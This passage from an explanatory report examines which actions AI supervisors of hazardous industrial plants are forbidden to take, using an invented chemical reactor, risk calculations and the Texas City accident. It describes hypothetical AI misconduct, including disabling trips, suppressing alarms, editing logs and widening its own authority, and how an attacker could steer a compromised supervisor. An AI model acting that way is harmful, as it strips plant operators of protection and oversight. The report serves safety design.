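| Lower the setpoint by 2 °C, within the batch's normal range | The effect is small and easy to undo | Allowed |
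| Start a batch with a new recipe | The recipe could be dangerous, but a chemist can check it before anything enters the vessel | Allowed with approval |
| Add more reagent than the cooling could handle | Nobody can remove the reagent, and it could react within minutes | Forbidden |
| Bypass the 110 °C trip | The next mistake may have nothing to stop it | Forbidden |

### Layer of protection analysis

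Engineers can put a number on what it costs to weaken a safeguard. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often a dangerous event starts and multiply by the probability of failure on demand of each independent protection layer. This probability is the chance that the safeguard does not work when it is needed. If the event starts $F$ times a year and the layers fail with probabilities $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on, harm occurs with frequency

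$$f = F \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots$$

Several companies developed the method separately in the 1990s, and Bridges and Dowell were the main writers of its first textbook, published in 2001. They describe the result as accurate to within about a factor of ten.

Analysts then compare the result with a target frequency, as Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) explains. The target reflects the risk that society will accept. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), that level depends on the context, and setting it requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public.

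For the invented reactor, assume that once a year the AI supervisor sends a setpoint high enough to cause a runaway reaction. Operators fail to deal with the 95 °C alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a thousand. With these invented figures, the frequency of a runaway is

$$1 \text{ a year} \times 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001 \text{ a year},$$

or one in 10,000 years on average. If the company's target is also 0.0001 a year, the design just meets it.

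Most of this protection comes from the trip. Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with each level covering a tenfold range of failure probability. SIL 1 covers 0.1 to 0.01, SIL 2 covers 0.01 to 0.001, and SIL 3 covers 0.001 to 0.0001. Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) is a common way to choose the level. In the invented example, the frequency would be 0.1 a year without the trip, so the trip has to reduce it a thousandfold, which puts it on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a study for Britain's safety regulator, reports that a British standards group suggested LOPA after Buncefield as a more consistent way to choose the level.

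If the AI supervisor can also disable the trip, the calculation cannot count the trip as protection. The runaway frequency becomes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. This is a thousand times higher than when the trip is counted, even though the trip's hardware is unchanged.

Giving the trip no credit may seem harsh, since the supervisor could send a bad setpoint without touching the trip. Let $q$ be the chance that, when it sends a harmful setpoint, it has also disabled the trip. Then

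$$f = 1 \times 0.1 \times \left[\,q + (1 - q) \times 0.001\,\right].$$

The result ranges from the original 0.0001 a year when $q$ is 0 to 0.1 when $q$ is 1. Even a $q$ of 0.01 gives about 0.0011 a year, 11 times the target. To give the trip full credit, engineers would have to show that $q$ is far below 0.001.

That would be very hard to show, because the two errors could easily have the same cause. If the supervisor wrongly concludes that the thermometers read too high, it has a reason both to raise the setpoint and to treat the trip as a nuisance. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA does not work when layers are not independent, and that analysts must then use fault trees or event trees, which can represent shared causes. But these methods would still need a value for $q$. If the supervisor cannot reach the trip, engineers can leave $q$ out of the calculation.

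A safeguard can be more likely to fail because someone has disabled it than because of its own faults. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, but it's useless if someone has closed the pipe leading to it. Bridges and colleagues report that, in several companies' studies, relief valves failed on demand with a probability of 0.001 to 0.02. The probability that someone had mistakenly left a nearby block valve closed, despite a tag sealing it open, was about 0.01 to 0.04. The committee writing an industry guideline therefore set the failure probability for this arrangement at 0.1 until a site proves that it does better or fits something more reliable.

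Bridges and colleagues say safety instrumented systems have the same problem. The usual SIL calculation covers only the instruments and leaves out the chance that someone has left the system in bypass. They say including such errors can lower a function from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

The alarm's factor of 0.1 also depends on what the AI supervisor can do. If the AI can silence the alarm, or if operators rely on it to explain what the alarm means, one error could both cause the overheating and prevent operators from responding properly. The estimate is one runaway a year if neither the alarm nor the trip can be counted as protection. The ban on weakening safeguards therefore has to cover alarms as well as trips.

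A LOPA result is only as reliable as its input figures. Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts take values from handbooks without checking them against their own plant. Some also multiply by extra factors, such as the chance that nobody is nearby, until the result meets the target. For the AI supervisor, the hardest figure to justify is the starting figure of one harmful setpoint a year.

### Why a good test record is not enough

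If tests could show that the AI supervisor almost never sends a harmful setpoint, engineers would have less need to restrict it. The difficulty is how much testing this would take. Assume that harmful setpoints occur at random, at a constant rate of $r$ an hour. The chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is then $e^{-rt}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate $r$ would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

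$$e^{-rt} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

For a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years on one reactor. If one failure occurs during the test, the test must run for about 474,000 hours.

By the same formula, safeguards greatly reduce the evidence engineers need. With the alarm and the trip in place, engineers need to show only that harmful setpoints occur less than once a year, which takes three failure-free years. Without safeguards, the AI supervisor would have to meet the target of 0.0001 a year by itself, and showing this would take 30,000 failure-free years.

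In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from the 1990s, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Observing even one failure would take about 10 billion hours on average, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They limited their conclusion that such reliability can't feasibly be quantified to failure rates below one in 10 million hours. A company with many identical plants could collect enough operating hours to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, which they call moderate.

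Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took a Bayesian approach, in which an observer updates a prior belief as evidence comes in. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test lasting a few months would probably miss almost all of these faults.

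The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the tests contain the same mix of conditions as real operation, that someone notices every failure and that the system does not change. A harmful setpoint that an operator corrects before the alarm sounds could easily go unrecorded, so the count of failures may be too low.

If the plant changes, the assumption about conditions no longer holds. In the invented reactor, deposits could build up on the cooling surfaces, or a new supplier's reagent could react faster. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software reliability always refers to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. The National Academies describe how machine learning often achieves a low overall error rate by accepting more errors in rare cases, so it performs worse if those cases become common.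 This is a problem for a plant because rare conditions, such as a cooling failure, are often the dangerous ones.

A model update replaces the system that engineers tested. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure due to the fix. If the supplier of the AI supervisor issued an update every three months, about 137 identical reactors would have to run continuously to collect 300,000 hours between updates.

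Simulation can speed this up. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can demonstrate very high reliability for a slow system if they can test it much faster than it runs in real life. A supervisor that sends a setpoint every five minutes makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours. A simulator that worked through one decision a second would finish in about six weeks. But the result would apply to the simulated reactor, which contains only the faults its builders thought to include, so simulation is better at finding failures than at proving they are rare.

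Later sources agree that testing alone falls short. The National Academies contrast the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on a well-known image-recognition test with the failure rates of safety-critical subsystems, which are below one in a billion. They call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, since the first figure is per image and engineers usually state the second per hour, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Their report, which describes the position at the end of 2024, also says that existing methods of mathematical verification cannot give meaningful safety guarantees for the large general-purpose models behind today's LLMs. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a summary from the IET, a British engineering institution, also says that techniques for checking AI do not yet give the same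 assurance as those for traditional software. One alternative it mentions is to set safety boundaries within which the AI must operate, and an unacceptable action class is one such boundary.

A good test record is still useful. Three years without a failure in an unchanged plant would support the estimate of less than one harmful setpoint a year, and engineers could then rely on the alarm and the trip for the remaining protection.

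### When an emergency calls for the banned action

The main objection to an outright ban is that it can itself cause harm. Suppose the thermometer that triggers the example reactor's trip fails and reads 115 °C when the contents are at 80 °C. The trip cools the contents until they thicken and the stirrer stalls. The latest charge of reagent stays in the vessel unreacted, where it can react all at once when the contents warm up again. An AI supervisor that compared several measurements might correctly conclude that the thermometer was faulty and that bypassing the trip was safest, but the ban would prevent it from doing so.

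Bridges and colleagues note that unnecessary shutdowns increase the risk of an accident when the plant restarts. A rule that always favours stopping is therefore not necessarily the safe choice.

One reply is to reserve the action for people. A shift supervisor could check the other thermometers and bypass the trip under the plant's own procedure. This works if someone qualified is there and has enough time, but not if the plant is unstaffed or evacuated, or if the contents are changing too fast. Sending someone to the vessel also puts that person in danger. Even a qualified person may be out of practice. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the skills.

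Engineers can instead give the job to fixed logic. They could fit three thermometers and have the trip act only when at least two read above 110 °C, so that one faulty thermometer could not set it off. For other emergencies, an interlock could add a chemical that stops the reaction. Engineers can test this kind of logic thoroughly because it does only a few things, but it handles only the emergencies its designers foresaw. Bye expects that some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong, and concludes that people must stay in the loop.

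A third approach is to define emergency modes, in which the list of permitted actions changes. When cooling fails, for example, the AI supervisor might gain permission to add the reaction-stopping chemical, which it could not do in normal operation. The difficulty is deciding when the mode begins, because a mistaken diagnosis can lift the restriction if the supervisor declares the emergency, and a faulty sensor can lift it if sensors trigger the mode. The National Academies similarly point out that detectors that check whether a system is still within the conditions it was designed for also make errors if they rely on machine learning. Emergency modes are safest when they only add protective actions and never let the AI system remove a safeguard.

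These replies don't cover every case. There could be an unforeseen emergency, with no one able to act, in which the AI supervisor is right and the ban makes things worse. Giving it access to the trip is justified only if such cases are common enough to outweigh the runaways that access would add, which is about $0.1 \times q$ a year by the LOPA formula above. Access would therefore have to prevent more than one runaway every 1,000 years if $q$ is 0.01, or more than one every ten years if $q$ is 1.

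Nobody is likely to know either number well. But engineers can make these emergencies rarer by improving the trip, as with the three thermometers, and they have no comparable way to make $q$ small without removing the access. This favours keeping the ban and working on the trip. The argument is much weaker for bans on protective actions, such as stopping the feed or opening the cooling. These can also cause trouble at the wrong moment, but a flat ban on either would remove a useful response and prevent very little harm.

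### Human approval as a middle category

Requiring approval lets the AI system propose something useful while a person can still refuse it. How much protection this gives depends on how long the person has to decide, what information they see and how often the system requests approval.

If the temperature is rising at 5 °C a minute, an operator who receives a request with the 95 °C alarm has three minutes to read it, check it and decide, while also dealing with the alarm. If the operator doesn't answer, the system has to treat the silence as refusal, because otherwise an absent operator would approve everything. That default is sensible for a risky action but dangerous for a protective one, which is another reason to let the supervisor stop the feed without asking.

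Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. An operator who sees only the AI system's explanation can judge whether it sounds reasonable, but not whether it is true. For a request to start a charge, the screen should show the stirrer speed, cooling flow and temperature directly from the instruments, along with what will happen if the operator refuses. The operator adds most by having information the AI system lacks, such as that a mechanic is about to work on the cooling pump.

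Frequent requests cause habituation, in which people approve out of routine. If the invented supervisor makes 20 requests in every eight-hour shift, operators see 21,900 a year. If only one of these is harmful, operators who approve everything without reading it are right more than 99.99% of the time, so their daily work would show almost no sign of a problem.

Bye suggests that an LLM could give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them active, which he calls a wild idea. Doing this with real commands would be reckless. But a plant could insert harmful requests that the control system would never carry out, even with approval, and check whether operators caught them.

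Planted requests would also test whether approval works. Bridges and colleagues say that a human action must be validated and documented before it can count as a protection layer, and that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Operators would have to catch 29 planted harmful requests in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. They would also have to be unable to tell the planted requests from real ones.

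Even then, approval might add nothing to the LOPA calculation. Under Bridges and colleagues' basic rule, analysts may count a work group, such as an operating shift, only once in the same scenario. If the shift that approves a setpoint also answers the alarm, analysts may apply only one factor of 0.1 for both tasks. An analyst who counted both separately would get 0.00001 runaways a year, one-tenth of the rate calculated under the rule. The rule is needed because operators who misunderstood the batch when they approved the setpoint may well misunderstand the alarm too.

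Approval therefore works best for infrequent decisions that can wait hours or days, such as running a new recipe or widening the range of permitted setpoints. A chemist or engineer from outside the shift then has time to review the proposal, and their judgement is more independent of the operators who would answer the alarm.

The AI system should be forbidden to request a bypass of the trip, even when there is plenty of time to review the request. Technicians who need to test the trip can get a permit without the system proposing it. If the system could ask, a tired or busy operator might approve the bypass, and the trip is there for occasions when both the system and the operator are wrong.

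## Which classes recur across industries?

Chemical engineers, nuclear engineers and robot makers guard against different accidents, but many of the actions they want to keep from AI systems are the same. Six classes recur:

1. altering or bypassing independent protection
2. driving the plant outside its safe operating envelope
3. starting equipment while people may be exposed
4. suppressing alarms, records or manual override
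5. acting on bad measurements or in an untested operating mode
6. widening its own authority

### Koelemij's list and the CISA guidance

The shortest list of bans comes from Koelemij, who writes that AI and optimisation systems should not be permitted to:

- modify shutdown logic
- change trip settings
- suppress safety functions
- bypass independent safeguards

All four bans protect the equipment that acts after control has failed. Process safety engineers assume that every operator, controller, sensor and program will eventually be wrong, so they don't let the system that runs the process also be its last protection. Koelemij applies the bans to conventional optimisers as well, because they too can raise output at the expense of safety. He would let AI advise, optimise and coordinate, as long as people limit, monitor and validate its authority and can override it.

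He also has a security reason. An attacker who falsified an AI supervisor's readings or altered its objective could make it move the plant towards danger in small, plausible steps while the supervisor appeared to work normally. In the invented reactor, a trip that the supervisor cannot access would still act at 110 °C, whether the supervisor was mistaken or compromised.

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is broader but forbids less. In a table of risks, under reliability, the agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They define safety as physical safety, so the warning is about harm to people and property, not data. The full wording is "AI such as LLMs", which leaves unclear whether the warning covers a small model trained for one task. Another table gives examples of AI in use, including controllers that run small pre-trained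 models to help maintain "a known safe state". The agencies therefore don't seem to exclude every learned component from work that affects safety.

CISA's guidance is voluntary and consists mostly of precautions. CISA first asks companies to consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, it advises them to limit the system's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises them to decide in advance how poor the system's output has to be before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. For AI that updates control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene, but not a ban.

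### Texas City, 2005

People made the mistakes in these classes long before plants used AI. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that several of these mistakes had combined.

Operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The start-up procedure required them to send liquid to storage through a control valve, but an operator had closed the valve. At 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the control system showed 2.4 metres. The indicator showed the level falling as the tower overfilled. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the tower had no automatic device to stop the feed.

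Liquid overflowed into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to the relief valves. Its weight roughly tripled the pressure there, and the valves opened for six minutes, releasing the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum.

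The CSB found that the unit started up even though staff had already reported faults in the level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure control valve. Managers also failed to apply BP's policy of clearing nonessential people from around a unit before start-up. The accident therefore involved driving equipment outside its safe limits, relying on a bad measurement and starting up with people exposed. The alarm failed by itself, but suppressing it would also have left the operators without its warning.

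An AI supervisor in the operators' place might have done no better. Continuing to feed the tower seems reasonable when its level appears to be falling, and a rule based on the level reading would have allowed it. A rule that compared the flow into the tower with the flow out would not have depended on the level indicator. The CSB says the control-room display did not make the imbalance between these flows clear.

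A list of forbidden actions would not have dealt with all the causes. The CSB also blames cost-cutting, reduced training and fatigue. The refinery had start-up procedures, but they were out of date, and operators had come to believe they could alter or ignore them. Software that enforces a rule would not develop the same habit, but the people who maintain it could come to believe they can change or disable the rule.

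### Altering or bypassing independent protection

This class covers the four actions on Koelemij's list. The hazard is that nothing may be left to stop the next fault. The tower at Texas City had no trip to bypass, but the accident shows the danger of running without one, because nothing stopped the feed after the level indicator and the alarm had failed.

*General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) contains a similar ban for machinery. It comes from DGUV Test, the testing and certification arm of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. Under these principles, neither the AI nor an intruder may modify a system's safety functions so that they no longer protect people. The safety-related parts of the control system must take priority over process control, including any AI.

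This wording is narrower than Koelemij's. If the AI supervisor in the invented reactor lowered the trip from 110 °C to 105 °C, people would be no less protected, so the change would arguably satisfy DGUV Test, but it would break Koelemij's rule. His rule is better for a plant because a system that can lower a trip setting can usually raise it too, and a lower setting would cause more unnecessary shutdowns. The only exception a plant needs is for people, such as technicians who test the trip under a permit.

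An AI system can also increase demand on protection systems without acting on them directly. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a power station's turbine. If it recommends too little maintenance, the turbine may trip more often. Each trip can lead to a reactor trip, which puts unnecessary demand on the reactor's safety systems. A ban on writing to the protection equipment would not prevent this, because the AI system never sends it a command. Engineers would have to catch the problem when they reviewed the maintenance plan.

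### Driving the plant outside its safe operating envelope

Most commands in this class are ordinary, such as opening a feed valve or raising a setpoint. They become dangerous when they take the plant beyond the conditions in which engineers have shown it to be safe. The operators at Texas City did this by continuing to fill the tower.

For Koelemij, the main test for any AI system with authority over a hazardous process is whether the AI, data and controls together could push the process outside its envelope, even when some of the data is wrong. CISA similarly advises companies to define thresholds for safe behaviour and to monitor the AI system's inputs and outputs.

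A plant can also become less safe while staying inside its envelope. Koelemij warns about the gradual erosion of operating margins. If the invented reactor's supervisor held the contents at 94 °C because the reaction was faster there, it would not set off the 95 °C alarm. But a small disturbance could push the temperature past the alarm, and operators would have less time to respond than if the batch had been at 80 °C. Engineers may therefore want to limit how long the supervisor can operate near the edge of the envelope, as well as forbid it to cross.

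The ban needs an exception for commands that bring the plant back towards safety. Suppose the contents have already reached 97 °C and the supervisor tries to lower the setpoint to 80 °C. The contents will stay above 95 °C for several minutes whatever the supervisor does, so a rule that blocks every command followed by a temperature above 95 °C would block the correct response.

### Starting equipment while people may be exposed

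One recurring class is starting equipment, restoring its power and restarting it after a stoppage. Equipment that starts unexpectedly can kill someone working on it, and process units are especially likely to go wrong during start-up. In the invented reactor, this class would include turning on the stirrer while a technician was inside the empty vessel.

Koelemij's four bans do not mention start-ups, and the CISA guidance does not treat them separately. The start-up ban comes from older rules for people, such as BP's policy of clearing the area. Later standards also dealt with where people are. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that the American Petroleum Institute responded to Texas City with a recommended practice that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. Moving the trailers protects people even if whoever starts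 the unit makes a mistake.

This rule is particularly hard for an AI supervisor to follow because plant instruments measure temperature and flow but rarely show who is standing beside a vessel. Cameras that recognise people could help, but DGUV Test warns that people's appearance varies too much for developers to fully specify in advance what such a system will encounter. A failure to detect anyone is therefore weak evidence that the area is empty. It is safer to require positive confirmation, such as a signed work permit and a locked gate, before the supervisor may start anything.

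The ban has to allow people nearby in some cases. BP's policy covered only nonessential people, since a start-up may need some operators nearby. Some industrial robots are designed to work beside people, and machine tools can run at a reduced speed that safety equipment monitors. For these machines, the forbidden action is starting at full speed or force while someone is within reach.

### Suppressing alarms, records or manual override

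Operators rely on alarms to notice that an AI system has made a mistake and on manual override to correct it. Investigators need records to find out what happened. An AI system that interferes with any of these makes its other mistakes harder to detect, correct or investigate.

Koelemij lists altered alarm priorities among the small changes an attacker could use to reduce a plant's safety margin. An AI supervisor might also suppress alarms for a seemingly helpful reason, such as giving operators fewer to read. CISA recognises that too many alarms are also a problem, because false ones from an AI system distract operators and can cause further errors. A reasonable exception would let the AI group or explain alarms but not hide the originals or change their limits.

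DGUV Test requires all data used in a decision to be timestamped and stored for a set period, so that someone can trace the decision later. CISA adds that logs should distinguish the AI system from human users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator might see that a setpoint was raised at 3 a.m. but not know whether a person or the AI raised it. The AI system must not be able to edit these logs.

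DGUV Test says people must be able to override the system or shut it down, and that an operator must always be able to take full control from an assistance system. Mascherona and colleagues show, however, that a handover can itself be dangerous. Their list of unsafe actions includes an operator taking back control during a phase that only the machine can handle safely, and the machine failing to take over when the operator is incapacitated. In their analysis, the machine must therefore sometimes override a person.

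The two positions are compatible if the plant distinguishes between stopping the AI system and taking over its work. An operator should always be able to stop the system, and conventional controllers can then hold the plant steady until someone is ready to take over. Where no safe fallback exists, as in some fast processes, engineers should question whether an AI system should be used there. Fixed logic that acts when an operator fails to respond could handle an operator's incapacity without giving the AI system general power to overrule people.

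### Acting on bad measurements or in an untested operating mode

When an AI system's data doesn't match the real plant, a command that is correct according to the data can be dangerous. Koelemij uses the broader term *control integrity* for the ability to keep a process within its intended limits even when data, timing or the AI system itself is unreliable. This includes checking that the data is fresh enough for the proposed action and that the action suits the current operating mode. He points out that data no attacker has touched can still be old, incomplete or unsuitable for the decision.

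At Texas City, a display showed only a twentieth of the real liquid depth. DGUV Test recommends redundant sensors and regular plausibility checks on any data that strongly affects a decision. CISA suggests training operators to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. For the invented reactor, a rule might forbid the supervisor to raise the setpoint if the latest temperature reading is more than 30 seconds old or if two thermometers differ by more than 3 °C. These figures are also invented.

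Operating modes such as start-up, normal running and shutdown can involve different dangers. An AI system trained and tested only on normal running has no record to support its use in a start-up. CISA recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in production, before any trial in the plant. It also warns of model drift, in which changes in the process make a model less accurate. A mode can therefore become untested again after engineers modify the plant.

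This ban should not apply to every command. If the thermometers disagree, the supervisor has less reason to heat the batch but may have more reason to stop the feed. Engineers can require good data for commands that add energy or material, and allow most protective commands even when the data is doubtful. They still need to check the exceptions, because a false reading can also cause a harmful shutdown.

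### Widening its own authority

An AI supervisor that may change a temperature setpoint by only 2 °C at a time must not be able to edit that limit. It also must not be able to give itself a new network connection, use an engineer's password or create another program with wider permissions. Any of these actions can undo every other ban, because the system can then permit a forbidden command and send it.

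Koelemij requires limits on AI's authority but does not list this class separately. CISA's advice on networks would close one route to it. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving it standing access to the network. They also warn that suppliers are building AI into OT devices, some of which need an internet connection to function. CISA expects more of these devices to have AI features for engineering and modifying control. A company that replaces a controller may therefore acquire an AI system with more authority than it intended. CISA advises buyers to ask suppliers for details of the AI features and for a way to disable them.

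A system that learns during operation can start doing more without any change to its permissions. DGUV Test explains that some systems keep adjusting their models while in use, so their behaviour changes after testing. It permits this only if continuous learning has no dangerous effect on safety functions. A stricter plant might freeze the model and require people to review each update.

The AI supervisor may reasonably gain extra permissions in a defined emergency if engineers chose them beforehand. It may also propose wider limits for people to consider, but it should never approve them itself, because a system that has misjudged the plant is likely to misjudge whether it needs more authority.

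### What changes between industries

The bans on tampering with protection, records and the system's own authority travel well, because they depend little on what the plant makes. Bans on particular operating commands are more local, partly because stopping the equipment does not have the same effect everywhere:

| Sector | What stopping does | Example of a local ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | Stops feed and heating, but a reaction may continue | Do not feed a tower while its outlet is closed |
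| Nuclear power | Stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still needs cooling | Do not reduce cooling because the reactor has shut down |
| Electricity grids | Can protect equipment, but may leave customers without power | Do not disconnect a district without the grid operator's decision |
| Industrial robots | Usually removes the danger quickly, unless the robot holds a load or a person | Do not move at full speed while someone is within reach |

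DGUV Test can treat shutting down and running in a restricted mode as normal safe responses for a machine. A grid operator cannot treat shutdown as safe by default, because a power cut could itself endanger people. For a chemical plant, the right response depends on the process.

The nuclear regulators also show that a local benefit can justify a permission that looks alarming in another industry. They discuss using AI to replace people who handle hazardous material through a glove box, a sealed container with gloves built into its wall. The AI might damage the container, but they suggest this risk could be negligible compared with the benefit of exposing workers to less radiation. Designers would still have to plan how to recover from a failure. The regulators add that a company with several reactors risks common-cause failure, in which the same AI fault affects every site.

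For electricity grids, the available evidence is more about AI that advises than AI that controls. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster. People still make the decisions in these current uses, but describing them does not prohibit others. The CISA guidance applies to grids as well as other critical infrastructure.

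These documents also have different purposes. The CSB was explaining an accident, DGUV Test was developing a basis for product tests, and the three nuclear regulators state that their paper contains neither requirements nor official guidance. A ban missing from one document may still appear in that industry's other rules. The agreement on protecting independent safeguards is more informative than a missing ban, because Koelemij and DGUV Test reached it for different kinds of equipment. The nuclear regulators similarly call for multiple independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends entirely on one layer.

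### May AI perform a safety function itself?

Even if everyone agrees that an AI supervisor must not touch the trip, engineers could build a trip that uses AI. For example, a learned model could monitor several measurements and shut down the hypothetical reactor when it detected the start of a runaway reaction.

Koelemij calls putting probabilistic, adaptive or opaque AI in a protective role "extremely difficult to justify and potentially dangerous". In his view, protection layers must remain deterministic, independently validated and separate from the systems that optimise the process.

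Determinism is the weakest of these requirements as an argument against AI. DGUV Test notes that a system that stops learning before use can behave the same way every time afterwards. A neural network with fixed settings can always give the same output for the same input, as a simple temperature switch does. But engineers can work out what the switch will do at any temperature, while they may not know how the network will respond to a combination of readings that nobody tested. Koelemij's case therefore depends mainly on validation.

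DGUV Test prefers conventional technology wherever it can do the job, but says this preference reflects the current state of the art and may have to change or be abandoned as technology advances. By this preference, the invented reactor should use conventional technology for its safety trip, because thermometers and simple logic can trip the plant at 110 °C. The preference is less helpful for a task such as recognising a person in a cluttered work area, which simple sensors may do poorly.

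For such tasks, DGUV Test allows AI to assist the part of a control system that makes safety decisions, subject to conditions on data, hardware and software. This part must follow a suitable functional safety standard and reach the level of safety that the risk assessment requires. But in 2021, DGUV Test reported that the three main standards it considered contained no requirements specific to AI. A manufacturer could try to meet the conditions but had no agreed way to show that it had. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a later technical report, addresses AI in safety functions but does not set requirements.

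The nuclear regulators classify AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. In the most demanding group, a failure would have serious consequences and a person would have too little time to check the output. This group may include AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. Either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage when it fails. The regulators say some uses would be "very challenging to justify", but they accept that better verification methods may eventually allow them.

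One obstacle is that layer of protection analysis requires a failure probability for the AI trip. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes the regulators' paper as saying that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Without that number, an analyst can't credit the AI trip with any risk reduction, so the calculated accident frequency stays the same however well the trip works in practice.

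Testing could give a rough limit on how often an AI trip fails. As with the planted requests for operators, 29 correct responses in a row would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in ten. Showing that it fails less than one time in 1,000, as in the invented reactor's original calculation, would take about 3,000 correct responses in a row. A simulator could run that many tests quickly, but they would not include a runaway reaction that nobody foresaw.

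Mascherona and colleagues argue that the essential criterion for sharing control of safety-critical functions is whether control can pass between the AI and a person with acceptable risk. They rule out fully autonomous operation. Under British law, a nuclear operator would have to reduce that risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This test doesn't require a number, but operators normally also compare the risk with numerical targets, and that comparison needs the missing failure figure. The paper assumes that AI is suitable, so it does not answer Koelemij's objection.

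A more cautious design lets AI request a shutdown but never prevent one. In the invented reactor, a learned model might detect unusual heating at 100 °C and request a trip, while the conventional trip at 110 °C kept its own sensors and logic. The company would treat the model as an aid and count no risk reduction from it in the risk calculation. Koelemij's bans would still hold if the model could only send this request and could not alter or block the conventional trip.

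This design can still cause harm if the model sends too many shutdown requests, because each restart carries risk. Before connecting the model, engineers would need to measure how often it sends false requests, for example by recording them for a year without acting on them. On a power grid, the equivalent action might cut off customers, so even a low rate of false requests could be unacceptable.

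## How is a class written so that a machine can check it?

A program can't check the instruction "Never overheat the reactor", though it is a sensible one to give a person. Suppose the AI supervisor in the invented reactor proposes a temperature setpoint of 91 °C. The instruction doesn't specify what temperature counts as overheating, so the program has nothing to compare with 91. It also describes a future state of the vessel, while the program has only a command to examine. And the contents can overheat without any change of setpoint, for example if the supervisor feeds reagent too fast. Engineers therefore have to break the instruction into tests that a program can run before a command reaches the equipment.

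The program that carries out these tests is a command gate, software outside the AI system that checks each proposed command and admits or blocks it. Each of its rules is a test with a true-or-false answer:

$$r(c, v, s, h) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}.$$

Here $c$ is the name of the command, such as "set temperature setpoint", and $v$ is the value that comes with it. The plant's state $s$ consists of the latest measurements, and the history $h$ is a log of earlier commands and their times. The gate blocks the command if any rule is true.

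This matches the definition of a class as a set of pairs $(s, a)$ of plant state and command, provided the state includes a record of past commands. Writing $h$ separately reminds the reader that someone has to keep that record. Software that guards LLM agents often keeps no such record. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that four existing safeguards each inspect one command or message at a time, so they could not detect a series of small steps.

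### Limits on values

The simplest rule is an absolute limit. The reactor's high alarm sounds at 95 °C. Suppose that the temperature can overshoot a new setpoint by 5 °C before it settles, and that the thermometer can read 2 °C too low. (These figures are invented, as are the others in the reactor's rules.) The highest acceptable setpoint is then

$$95 - 5 - 2 = 88 \text{ °C}.$$

If the setpoint is 88 °C and the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the contents settle at 90 °C and peak at 95 °C. The gate blocks a command when the rule is true, which means that $c$ is "set temperature setpoint" and $v > 88$, so it blocks the proposed setpoint of 91 °C. A lower limit on the setpoint would stop the supervisor from chilling the contents until they thicken.

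An absolute limit still allows a jump from 80 °C to 88 °C in one command, so engineers add a limit on the rate of change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, write both kinds of limit for a machine that carries a long strip of film over motor-driven rollers:

$$u_{\min} \le u_i(t) \le u_{\max}, \qquad |\dot{u}_i(t)| \le \dot{u}_{\max}.$$

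The torque of motor $i$ at time $t$ is $u_i(t)$, and $\dot{u}_i(t)$ is how fast it is changing. The first limit keeps the torque within a range, and the second prevents abrupt changes that could damage the motors. Both must hold for every motor at every moment.

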